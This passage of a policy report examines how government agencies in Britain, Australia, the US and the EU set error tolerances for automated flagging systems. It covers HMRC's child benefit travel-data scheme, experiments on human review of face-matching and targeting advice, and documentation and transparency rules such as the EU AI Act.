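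The agency had refunded about $21 million by 2017, but people who had lost homes or gone bankrupt had sued in 2015 for damages as well. The state argued first that many had filed too late and then that they could not claim damages at all. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the second argument in 2022, and the state agreed that year to pay $20 million. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) calculates that those affected waited nearly nine years for the settlement.

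### Britain tested one process and used another

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents generally lose the benefit if they move abroad, but many do not report the move. HMRC therefore asked the Home Office to match claimants against records of international flights. Airlines collect most of this data before departure, so it includes passengers who booked a flight and never boarded. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data alone could not establish where someone lived.

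HMRC, unlike the Australian and Michigan agencies, measured its error rate in advance. In a pilot from March to December 2024, experienced staff first checked employers' tax records and ruled out anyone who was evidently still working in Britain. HMRC suspended payments to the rest and asked them to prove they lived in the country. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) compares the pilot with the first national rollout, which began in August 2025.

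| | Pilot | First rollout, as of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by the employment check | 527, before suspension | 5,327, after suspension |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Families found ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Share of suspended families who were eligible | 39% | 59% |

Even in the pilot, almost two in five suspensions affected a family entitled to the money. HMRC considered this a strong result because only about half of its other child benefit enquiries found fraud or error. It cited the high proportion of ineligible claims to justify suspending payments immediately. A cross-government board that oversees data sharing reviewed the results and recommended a wider rollout.

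At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff moved the employment check to the end of the process. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from its tax credits work, but they were not yet available, and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, gave MPs a less specific explanation in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He said that the change was meant to streamline the process, and that the judgement that it would make no material difference was "the wrong one".

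HMRC could have used its own pilot to calculate how much the check reduced the share of wrongful suspensions. The check removed 527 people, and 1,411 of those whose payments HMRC then suspended turned out to be eligible. Without the check, HMRC would have suspended payments to 4,183 people, about 1,938 of them wrongly, or 46 per cent instead of 39. Participants in the workshop did not formally assess this risk. The scheme had no senior responsible owner, and the auditors found that staff took the decision at too low a level. HMRC did not tell the data-sharing board about the decision because it regarded the check as an internal matter.

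The missing check explains only part of the increase to 59 per cent. The Home Office data now covered absences over five years instead of one, a change that HMRC noticed only after the rollout had started. As a result, people who had lived abroad and returned, or whose child was born after the absence, were more likely to lose payments. HMRC attributes the increase mainly to a later decision to let parents confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which may have led it to accept some ineligible families.

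Many parents also found it hard to prove they were eligible. HMRC sent those whose records showed travel to most European countries an untested 14-page form with 73 questions. Staff opened each enquiry and suspended each payment by hand, so HMRC could correctly say that it had not automated these decisions. But the staff lacked the information that would have cleared thousands of families.

### What Parliament and the regulators found

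HMRC noticed the problem in mid-October 2025, when calls from parents rose sharply and MPs began to complain. The Guardian and The Detail, a Northern Irish news site, had exposed HMRC's use of bookings for flights that were never taken, and the National Audit Office's inquiry followed, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. At the end of October, HMRC stopped opening new enquiries and ran a simplified employment check on the existing ones.

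HMRC's count of wrong suspensions kept changing. Marks told the Treasury Committee in January 2026 that 17,048 families, or 71 per cent, had proved eligible by the end of December. In March, HMRC corrected the December total to 12,800. By 27 July it had found 14,400 families eligible, or 61 per cent of the roughly 23,700 cases it had closed, according to Marks (2026).

The 61 per cent figure still depends on how HMRC classifies people who never replied. HMRC ends their payments and counts them as ineligible, although some may have missed the letters. Conversely, some people confirmed as eligible by telephone may have been ineligible. The figure is therefore HMRC's best count of its mistakes, but the true percentage could be higher or lower.

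The errors were worst in Northern Ireland, where many people fly out of Belfast and return through Dublin and across the land border. Of 826 families investigated there, 744 (90 per cent) were eligible. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, suggested to MPs that the pilot had missed this because it probably included only about 140 Northern Irish cases. But 140 cases are enough to reveal an error rate near 90 per cent if someone calculates Northern Ireland's rate separately. The employment check may have hidden part of the problem by removing some of these families first.

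The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said it was in contact with HMRC and considering the information it had received, according to The Detail's *63% of parents wrongly targeted in HMRC child benefit fraud crackdown*. The regulator does not appear to have announced a finding on whether HMRC broke the law.

HMRC resumed the scheme in March 2026, after restoring the employment check and adding rail and ferry records. It now gives parents at least a month to reply before it suspends anything. Of about 650 new cases closed by late July, almost half involved ineligible families. The other families were entitled to the benefit, but a wrong flag now usually means some paperwork instead of lost income. The National Audit Office recommended that HMRC state how much risk it is willing to accept in such schemes, so that staff can apply the same standard. Marks has promised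 to implement all the auditors' recommendations.

### Did dropping the checks save money?

Removing a check saves resources immediately, but the extra errors cause harm later, often to someone else. If an experienced officer needed 15 minutes to look up each family's employment records, checking all 23,794 cases would have taken about 5,950 hours, or less than four years of one person's work. HMRC instead handled more than 22,500 calls from parents, rechecked every open case and paused new enquiries for four months. The first rollout saved an estimated £60 million, less than the £128 million HMRC had expected for the year, mainly because HMRC completed fewer enquiries than planned.

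The Royal Commission calculated that Robodebt saved about A$406 million but cost about A$971 million to run and unwind. The government had promised savings of more than A$4.7 billion in successive budgets. The cost figure does not include the A$475 million in compensation agreed in 2025.

The usual measure of success, savings per pound spent, makes such decisions easier. HMRC forecast that its travel-data work and some smaller schemes would save about £14 for every £1 it spent. That ratio leaves out the cost to eligible families, who may have to borrow or miss bills while they wait for their payments to resume. By April 2026 HMRC had paid 51 of these families a total of £3,200 in compensation.

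## Does human review catch the errors that a threshold lets through?

Reviewers catch some wrong flags, but in most experiments they miss a large share and also reject some correct ones. This matters because British police, the Israeli military and the DWP all defend their systems by saying a person checks each recommendation. Review tends to work best when the reviewer has evidence the software did not use.

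### Looking again at a face

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 American adults whether each of 78 pairs of photographs showed the same person. After answering, participants saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and could change their own. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time. Participants were right 65.3 per cent of the time alone and 78.9 per cent with the system's help, so they would have done better by accepting all of its answers.

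Reviewers are there to catch the system's mistakes, however, and its advice did harm on the pairs it got wrong. Participants saw 774 wrong verdicts, and in 138 of those cases they switched from a correct first answer to the system's wrong one.

Police who search a database have a harder task, because they must choose from a list. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested this task in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, using software from Cognitec, a company whose software British police later used. It searched more than a million Australian passport photographs and returned the eight most similar faces. Half the lists included an older photograph of the person sought. Untrained participants gave the right answer for 47.6 per cent of lists, 24 passport officers who used such software at work for 48.1 per cent, and seven specialist examiners for 69.1 per cent. Passport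 officers with more years in the job were no more accurate. White and colleagues note that larger databases make the reviewer's job harder because they produce more convincing look-alikes.

In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) gave 180 untrained people lists of 50 faces, modelled on the Italian police system. When the right person was absent, participants still picked somebody from 28 per cent of the lists if the faces appeared together in a grid, and from about 40 per cent if they appeared one or four at a time.

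### How a score or a label shifts judgement

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Labels showing an earlier decision about the pair shifted the ratings, whether volunteers believed a computer or a person had made that decision. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) found that wrong labels reduced accuracy in all three of their experiments.

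Numerical scores have a less consistent effect. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 American adults a robber caught on camera and three candidates, all presumably innocent, who were randomly assigned match scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as most like the robber's, but the 74 per cent who accused someone chose each of the three men about equally often. Naser and colleagues likewise found that displaying similarity percentages had no significant overall effect on accuracy.

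A second task replaced the scores with random biographical details. Of the participants who accused someone, 51 per cent chose the man with a supposed record of similar crimes. The two tasks are not perfectly comparable because the first used white faces and the second used Black faces. The software's ranking can also sway professionals. In an earlier experiment that Stewart and Kukucka describe, researchers shuffled a computer's list of possible fingerprint matches. Examiners still spent longest on the print at the top and were most likely to declare it a match.

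Seeing a similarity score may even help reviewers. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave 110 Londoners 160 pairs of faces, a tenth of which showed two different people. The face recognition system made no errors, and no participant was as accurate. Participants who saw only its verdict, "match" or "mismatch", became more inclined to call any pair a match. Those who saw a similarity score shifted less, apparently because they could tell a narrow match from a clear one. Both groups were equally good at telling matches from mismatches.

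### Forty-two matches on London streets

In six early trials of live facial recognition, officers rejected 16 of 42 matches as not credible and accepted 26, according to Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019). The officers lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, 14 of whom had been misidentified.

Review therefore helped, since only eight of the 42 matches (19 per cent) were confirmed as correct, compared with 36 per cent of the stops. If all 16 rejected matches were wrong, officers caught 16 of 30 errors, or 53 per cent. That is a rough estimate from a small sample, and the force criticised the report's findings. The force's later figures do not settle the question because they do not show whether officers rejected the four false alerts that ended without a stop or failed to reach the people flagged.

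### Friend, enemy or civilian

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested their adviser was. They changed their answer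 in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still being tested.

Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment cannot prove it, because the cadets also knew more about AI and took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians.

People were far easier to sway in the two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in uncertain conditions and decide whether to kill. A robot then disagreed with them at random, yet they reversed their decisions in most of these cases. The results may differ from those of the aircraft task because that task gave people a way to check the advice.

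People may not notice how much they rely on such advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military settings, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following its advice blindly. But the study relied on participants' written reasons, while Holbrook and colleagues measured what people did.

Reviewers can also do harm by overruling software when it is correct. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

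### Whose errors do officials correct?

The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people follow predictions about teachers' performance that contradict other evidence. In their first two experiments, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. But in the second, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

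This selective pattern did not appear in a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers think had made officials more alert to discrimination.

Selective review can create a bias that the software does not have. Suppose a program wrongly flags 100 people in each of two groups, and caseworkers clear 60 in the first group but 40 in the second. Then 40 innocent people in the first group and 60 in the second face an investigation.

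### The error rate of software and reviewer together

To find how many errors remain after review, an agency needs to know how often its reviewers accept wrong flags and how often they accept correct ones:

wrong flags left = wrong flags × share of wrong flags that reviewers accept

correct flags left = correct flags × share of correct flags that reviewers accept

The table applies this to the invented system from the first section at its original threshold, assuming reviewers accept 90 per cent of correct flags.

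| Wrong flags that reviewers catch | Wrong flags left | Correct flags left | Share of remaining flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 810 | 86% |
| 90% | 990 | 810 | 55% |
| 99% | 99 | 810 | 11% |

At the looser threshold, reviewers who catch nine in ten wrong flags still leave 990 of them, alongside 810 correct ones. The stricter threshold produced 1,980 wrong flags and 700 correct ones. Reviewers who catch only half of those errors also leave 990 wrong flags, but the agency finds only 630 targets. A loose threshold with excellent review can therefore be better than a strict one with mediocre review.

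Multiplying the two error rates gives the correct combined rate only if the reviewer's errors are independent of the software's. If the software wrongly flags 10 per cent of innocent people, and a reviewer working alone would also wrongly pick out 10 per cent, multiplying gives 1 per cent, or 990 of the 99,000 innocent people.

Multiplying the two error rates is correct only if the software and the reviewer make unrelated mistakes. Suppose that 19,800 of the innocent people closely resemble targets and the rest plainly do not. The software wrongly flags half of the look-alikes, or 9,900 people, and nobody else. The reviewer also gets half of the look-alikes wrong and nobody else. Each has an error rate of 10 per cent, but the reviewer will accept about 4,950 of the wrong flags, five times as many as multiplication predicts. If the reviewer is also inclined to trust the software, even more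 will get through. If both rely on the same false record, as happened with the Iranian school, review may remove no errors.

Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that people and facial recognition software tend to be wrong about the same pairs of faces. The overlap is only partial, so human review can still catch some of the software's errors.

Experts can also overlook the overlap between an AI's prediction and their own information. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists treated the two as independent evidence and gave the AI too little weight. On average, the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance, but information that the AI lacked did.

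### Why reviewers miss more errors in some conditions

Reviewers have good reason to trust software that is usually right. Suppose a visible discrepancy, such as a different hairline, appears in 60 per cent of wrong matches and 10 per cent of correct ones. If half of all alerts are wrong, an alert with that discrepancy has an 86 per cent chance of being wrong. If only one alert in 208 is wrong, as in the Metropolitan Police's figures, the chance is about 3 per cent. Officers who believe the alert despite the discrepancy are reasoning correctly, but they will stop the wrong person when the alert is one of the rare errors.

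In an earlier experiment that Mueller and colleagues cite, people missed a quarter of mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatches, and nearly half when only a tenth were. Fewer errors got through when mismatches were rarer, about 50 in every 1,000 pairs instead of 125. A stricter threshold is therefore still worth having, but an agency cannot assume that its reviewers will catch the same share of errors after raising it. People who check language models face a similar difficulty. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of such checking and concludes that it is hard to usefully help judges who can see the output of an AI that is mostly right.

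A loose threshold also leaves reviewers less time for each case. In the invented system, 180 hours of staff time allows one minute per flag at the original threshold and four minutes at the stricter one.

Very short checks, such as the 20-second ones reported in Gaza, might make people accept more of a machine's errors, but the evidence is mixed. In the study by Hua and colleagues, when the system was wrong, participants lost 31 per cent of their initial accuracy if they had seen the faces for ten seconds, and about 45 per cent if they had seen them for two or five. The difference was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computer-assisted pathology, also describes earlier findings on time pressure as inconsistent.

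Paperwork can discourage reviewers from rejecting a flag. Suppose a rejection takes ten minutes to justify and an acceptance takes none. A reviewer who thinks that accepting a wrong flag is as bad as 20 minutes of extra work will reject only flags that seem more than 50 per cent likely to be wrong. If the justification takes two minutes, that threshold falls to 10 per cent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort.

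An agency can reverse this imbalance by making acceptance the harder choice, as Detroit's settlement does by requiring extra approvals.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

Most participants in these experiments were online volunteers with little at stake, so the results may exaggerate how much professionals defer to machines. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine of the studies it reviewed and no evidence of it in four. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did their usual kind of task.

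The experiments are also too easy because the photographs are often clearer than CCTV stills and wrong answers are often far more common than they would be at work. The Australian passport officers did no better than untrained people at a task based on their own job, so professional status does not guarantee accuracy.

Real reviewers can also look for new evidence, which most of these experiments did not allow. A police officer can ask a person's name, and HMRC's staff could look up a parent's employment records. An analyst choosing a target for an air strike cannot question the person and must look for other intelligence.

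### Better reviewers, blind review and second opinions

Choosing reviewers who are good at matching faces has the clearest benefit. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that seven "super-recognisers", people with exceptional face recognition ability, scored 76 per cent on the passport test, while students scored 46 per cent. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the people who did best with a machine's help also tended to be good at matching faces without it.

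Training has a weaker record. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 12 studies, which found that training facial reviewers produced no overall improvement. The specialist examiners in the passport experiment had more training than the other officers, but they also had more practice at detailed comparisons and more chance to learn from colleagues, so their results do not show which of these helped.

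Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding scores and criminal records, and shuffling the candidates. Reviewers could instead record a judgement before they see the score. This would show when they changed their minds but would not prevent it, since participants in Hua and colleagues' study also answered first and still gave up correct answers. Stewart and Kukucka also suggest showing candidates one at a time, as in some police line-ups, but Naser and colleagues found more false picks with that layout than with a grid. The DWP already hides its model's risk ratings from caseworkers.

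A second reviewer helps most if they do not know the first one's decision. Curley and colleagues cite experiments in which people matched faces more accurately in pairs. In their own experiment, with 195 participants, telling people what a supposed super-recogniser had decided influenced their answers, and those with better face recognition were no less affected. If two reviewers each accept half of the wrong flags and both must approve a flag, a quarter of the wrong flags get through when their mistakes are unrelated, but half get through when they make the same mistakes, the same as with one reviewer.

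An agency could also send its reviewers only the doubtful cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people checking facts online put in less effort when an AI was confident. The best policy in their experiment automated the confident cases and sent the uncertain ones to people. But that policy would remove human review from cases where the AI is confident but wrong, and an agency that promises a human decision in every case could not adopt it.

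Agencies can measure how well their reviewers perform by planting cases with known answers. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding the faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as someone who had died before it happened. If reviewers accept 30 of 100 planted wrong matches, they probably accept between 21 and 40 per cent of the software's real wrong matches, provided the planted ones are as convincing.

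## What must agencies write down, and who can check it?

Agencies in the European Union, the United States and Britain must document a good deal about the software they use to flag people, but none of the main rules requires them to publish how many people they are willing to flag wrongly. The strictest requirements, in the EU's AI Act, do not apply until December 2027 and do not cover the armed forces. Regulators and auditors who have examined agencies' records have often found gaps.

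### Five questions

The table compares the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, the 2025 memorandum that governs American federal agencies, and the British rules now in force. Military targeting falls largely outside all three.

| Question | EU AI Act | American federal memorandum | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must anyone set a tolerable error rate? | Partly: developers must fix test limits in advance | No | No, though police have a guideline for live cameras |
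| Who sets it? | The developer | Nobody, but an official must sign to accept the risk | For live cameras, each force's senior responsible officer |
| Must they record it? | Yes, in the technical file | No, only the expected benefits and risks | No, only the risks |
| Must they publish it? | No, though the accuracy of benefit systems will be public | No | No |
| Must they log changes? | Developers must; the Act does not expressly require agencies to log a new threshold | No, but a major change requires a new assessment | No general duty |

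Only the AI Act comes close to requiring a limit on error rates. Developers must test a high-risk system against measures and thresholds that they set beforehand and that suit its purpose. They could choose a limit of 1 per cent or 10 per cent wrong flags, as long as they can defend the choice.

The Act gives this task to the developer, which is usually the vendor. A police force that buys the software can still choose its own threshold within the vendor's instructions. The American official who signs for a system accepts its risks as a whole and need not state an error rate. In Britain, the senior responsible officer's role comes from professional guidance, and benefit agencies have no equivalent guidance.

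A record of a system's measured accuracy doesn't show the highest error rate the agency would accept. If an agency records only that 5 per cent of its flags were wrong last year, nobody can tell whether it would have stopped using the system at 10 per cent.

British police decided in October 2024 to lower the face-matching threshold for database searches, and no rule required them to tell the public or the regulator. The case shows why it matters that agencies log such changes. Even the AI Act might not have exposed a change like this. It requires face-matching systems to log the time of each use, the database searched, the pictures that produced a match and the people who checked it, but not the threshold.

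### The AI Act

The Act's high-risk category includes software that identifies people from their faces and software that public authorities use to decide who may receive or keep a benefit. These systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the developer must declare in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. The Act sets no figure, but it directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks for measuring accuracy, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* shows, so technical bodies may eventually provide numbers.

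Developers must name the measure they use but may choose which one. The developer of the hypothetical system from the first section could truthfully declare that it classifies 90 per cent of people correctly, even though 92 per cent of its flags are wrong.

An agency that uses a high-risk system must follow the system's instructions, assign trained people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe the likely harms and the groups at risk, but need not estimate how many people the system will wrongly flag.

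Two competent people must separately confirm a face match before anyone acts on it. According to the text reproduced by Blue Note Logic, a company that sells compliance software, EU or national lawmakers can remove this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. A wrong match in these fields can lead to arrest or deportation. Detroit's settlement also requires two approvals but has no such exception.

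Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database. Developers of benefit systems must upload their instructions for use, so anyone will be able to read the accuracy they declare. Police and migration systems go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read, and their developers do not have to upload the instructions.

The Act limits the purposes of live facial recognition rather than its error rate. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using the technology in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban covers only systems that identify people remotely and in real time, so searches of stored pictures remain legal.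 If this rule prevents nine in ten scans, it also prevents roughly nine in ten false alerts without any change to the software.

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in law enforcement, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) explains that the delay was meant to allow standards and support to be ready first. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates the change to 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

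The AI Act excludes software used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. If a European army built a program like Lavender, the Act would not require it to declare the program's accuracy. Additional Protocol I requires its member states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful, but not to publish the review.

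### American federal agencies

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets the current rules for federal agencies. It is a memorandum from Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Its safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning software whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Identifying criminal suspects, matching faces and detecting benefit fraud are all presumed to qualify.

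Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects how it is expected to perform in real use. If the vendor withholds the code and the model, the agency has to test the system from outside, for example by submitting cases and observing the output. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the purpose, the data, the expected benefits and the possible harm to the public. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

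These steps would identify someone who answers for the system. Investigators could not identify such a person for several of the failures described in earlier sections. But the reviewer works for the same agency, and Vought requires agencies to let trained and accountable officials accept risks at the "lowest appropriate level". This speeds up decisions but can leave a serious choice to junior staff, as happened when British tax officials moved the employment check that had protected families from wrongful suspensions.

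An agency has three main ways to avoid some or all of the safeguards:

- **Reclassification.** An official can declare in writing that a system is not high-impact because its output is not a principal basis for any decision. An agency that treats face matches only as leads might argue this, although human oversight does not by itself exempt a system.
- **A waiver.** The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and renew it every year.
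- **A pilot.** Small, temporary trials are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, though the agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable.

Agencies must publish a summary of each reclassification and waiver, with reasons, as far as the law allows. The memorandum does not require this for pilot programs.

Most agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of the AI they use. The January 2026 entry for Mobile Fortify listed testing as unfinished. This did not in itself breach the memorandum, because agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the safeguards. From that date, an agency had to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply, unless it had a waiver.

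The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish inventories, and the memorandum excludes AI that is part of a national security system. By law, that category includes systems for commanding troops and systems built into weapons, so it covers most targeting software. Agencies can also withhold too much by applying the classification too broadly. In guidance issued under the previous administration, OMB (2024) warned them not to apply it "lightly" and noted that federal law limits the grounds for using it.

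The memorandum binds only federal agencies and gives the public no rights, so a person whom the software wrongly flags cannot sue for a breach of it. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and the AI Act has a similar exclusion. Under the memorandum, a formula like Robodebt's income averaging would therefore need no impact assessment, however many false debts it produced.

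### Britain's transparency and equality rules

British departments must publish descriptions of their more important algorithms under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that became compulsory for central government in 2024. It has fields for the tool's owner, its purpose, the role of human decision-makers and the model's performance, but none for the highest error rate the owner will accept. Departments can withhold details that they could refuse to release under freedom of information law, as the DWP did in its entry for the Universal Credit advances model. Police forces can publish entries voluntarily.

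Data protection law requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before using personal data in a way likely to pose a high risk to people. If the organisation cannot reduce that risk, it must consult the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). It does not have to publish the assessment. Police must also log who views or changes personal records, but these logs would not show that someone had changed a match threshold.

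In England the equality duty does not require a written assessment, but a public body without one will struggle to prove in court that it considered the effects on different groups. The duty has probably done more than any other British rule to expose error rates, because the *Bridges* ruling required police forces to check their cameras for bias.

### The planned facial recognition law

Police in England and Wales rely mainly on their own policies for facial recognition, and in the *Thompson* case the High Court left the choice of policy to others. Ball (2026), in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*, describes the result as a stand-off in which courts defer to Parliament, which does not act.

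After a consultation that closed on 12 February 2026, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced on 4 November that a new law would cover other public bodies as well as the police. A single oversight body would take over the work of several existing ones. Under the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), this body could in extreme cases seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology. Independent testers would have to check systems for bias by age, sex and race, and the government would write a binding code of practice in consultation with the new body.

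The announcement contains no maximum error rate. William Webster, the government's independent Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked who would "determine the efficacy and acceptability" of each use. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he also asked how national technical standards will emerge and whether the new body will have enough money. On 17 November, the date of the statement, the government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules.

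A limit could go in the Act itself, in the code or in a standard set by the new body. A figure in an Act would be slow to change as the software improved. A code is easier to revise, and so easier to loosen if forces complain about lost matches. The ICO favours clearly defined, objective requirements in legislation but wants any new regime to build on data protection law (*Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026). Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that digital rights groups sent the Home Office a list of minimum protections in June.

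### What the ICO found in five police forces

The ICO began auditing police use of facial recognition in 2025, starting with South Wales and Gwent, and published findings from five forces on 18 August 2026. It made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part (Winson, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*). The areas needing improvement included senior oversight, staff training, records of how forces used and shared personal information, and checks on accuracy and bias. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that forces complied better when using live cameras than when searching stored photographs.

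That difference matters because forces publish much less about their searches of stored photographs. The police inspectorate's review of those searches also found that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

The audits test whether a force follows data protection law, so a force could pass without a limit on false alerts. They also depend on cooperation. The ICO's *Essex Police* (2026) records that the force consented to its audit. The ICO can compel an audit, but consent probably makes forces more open about their problems.

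Essex Police had already paused its cameras before the auditors came. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) says it had warned almost a year earlier that the force had not checked its software's accuracy. It also says the cameras had scanned 2.5 million faces by the time of the pause. A single audit cannot replace routine testing, which the ICO now recommends for every force.

### Registers with missing entries

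A public register helps only if agencies fill it in. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the British government had published 33 transparency records by that January. The Dutch government set up a national algorithm register after the childcare benefits scandal, but when the Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government in 2024, it found only 5 per cent of them in the register. Agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems in use.

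The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported similar findings in December 2023. Of 20 agencies that listed AI systems in their inventories, 15 had left out required information or entered it wrongly. In 2021 it had found that 13 federal agencies did not track which outside facial recognition systems their employees used. Such an agency cannot know its error rate, because it does not know how many searches its staff have run. Compliance may have improved since these audits, which came before the 2025 memorandum.

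Auditors find more when they examine individual systems. In 2022 the Dutch Court of Audit tested nine government algorithms against basic requirements, and only three met them all. The police had not checked whether their crime-prediction system was biased. Britain's National Audit Office went further in its inquiry into child benefit, recommending that the tax authority state how much risk it will accept. That recommendation comes closer to requiring an error limit than anything in the British rules.

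### How the public found out

Much of the evidence in earlier sections reached the public because someone sued, campaigned or talked to a journalist.

| What became known | How |
|---|---|
| When the Metropolitan Police changed their camera threshold | Evidence in a High Court case against the force |
| That police chiefs raised the database threshold and then lowered it | Internal documents that journalists saw |
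| That the DWP's fraud model flagged some groups more often | A freedom of information request by campaigners |
| How many people Durham police had profiled | A freedom of information request by campaigners |
| How Rotterdam's model scored people | Requests by journalists, and data the city released by accident |
| Who wrote ShotSpotter's accuracy guarantee | Testimony in a San Francisco court |
| The 10 per cent error rate reported for Lavender | Anonymous intelligence officers |
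| Why an Iranian school was on an American target list | Anonymous officials and satellite pictures |
| How many false alerts London's cameras gave | The force's own annual report |

Only the last of these was a routine official publication. Agencies have also released important figures late or under outside pressure, as the DWP did with its fairness assessment. The Home Office published the test of the police database about 21 months after it first saw the draft findings.

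Relying on these routes gives a skewed picture, because journalists and campaigners can investigate only the agencies they have heard about. The best-documented systems are not necessarily the worst. Rotterdam handed over its model and attracted more criticism than cities that refused. An agency that keeps no figures has nothing to release or leak, so it may look better than one that measured its mistakes.

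Each route has limits. Freedom of information laws let agencies withhold material that could harm policing or national security. A lawsuit needs a claimant who knows that software was involved, and a settlement can end the case before a court examines the evidence. Sources inside armies risk prosecution and usually stay anonymous, which makes their accounts hard to check.

### Should thresholds stay secret?

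Officials argue that publishing the details of a system helps people evade it. A fraudster who learns that a model looks for recent changes of address, for example, will avoid changing address. Vought's memorandum reflects this concern: it tells agencies to publish the code they commission where practicable, but exempts code whose release would endanger national security, public safety or the agency's own work. Vendors add that their designs are trade secrets.

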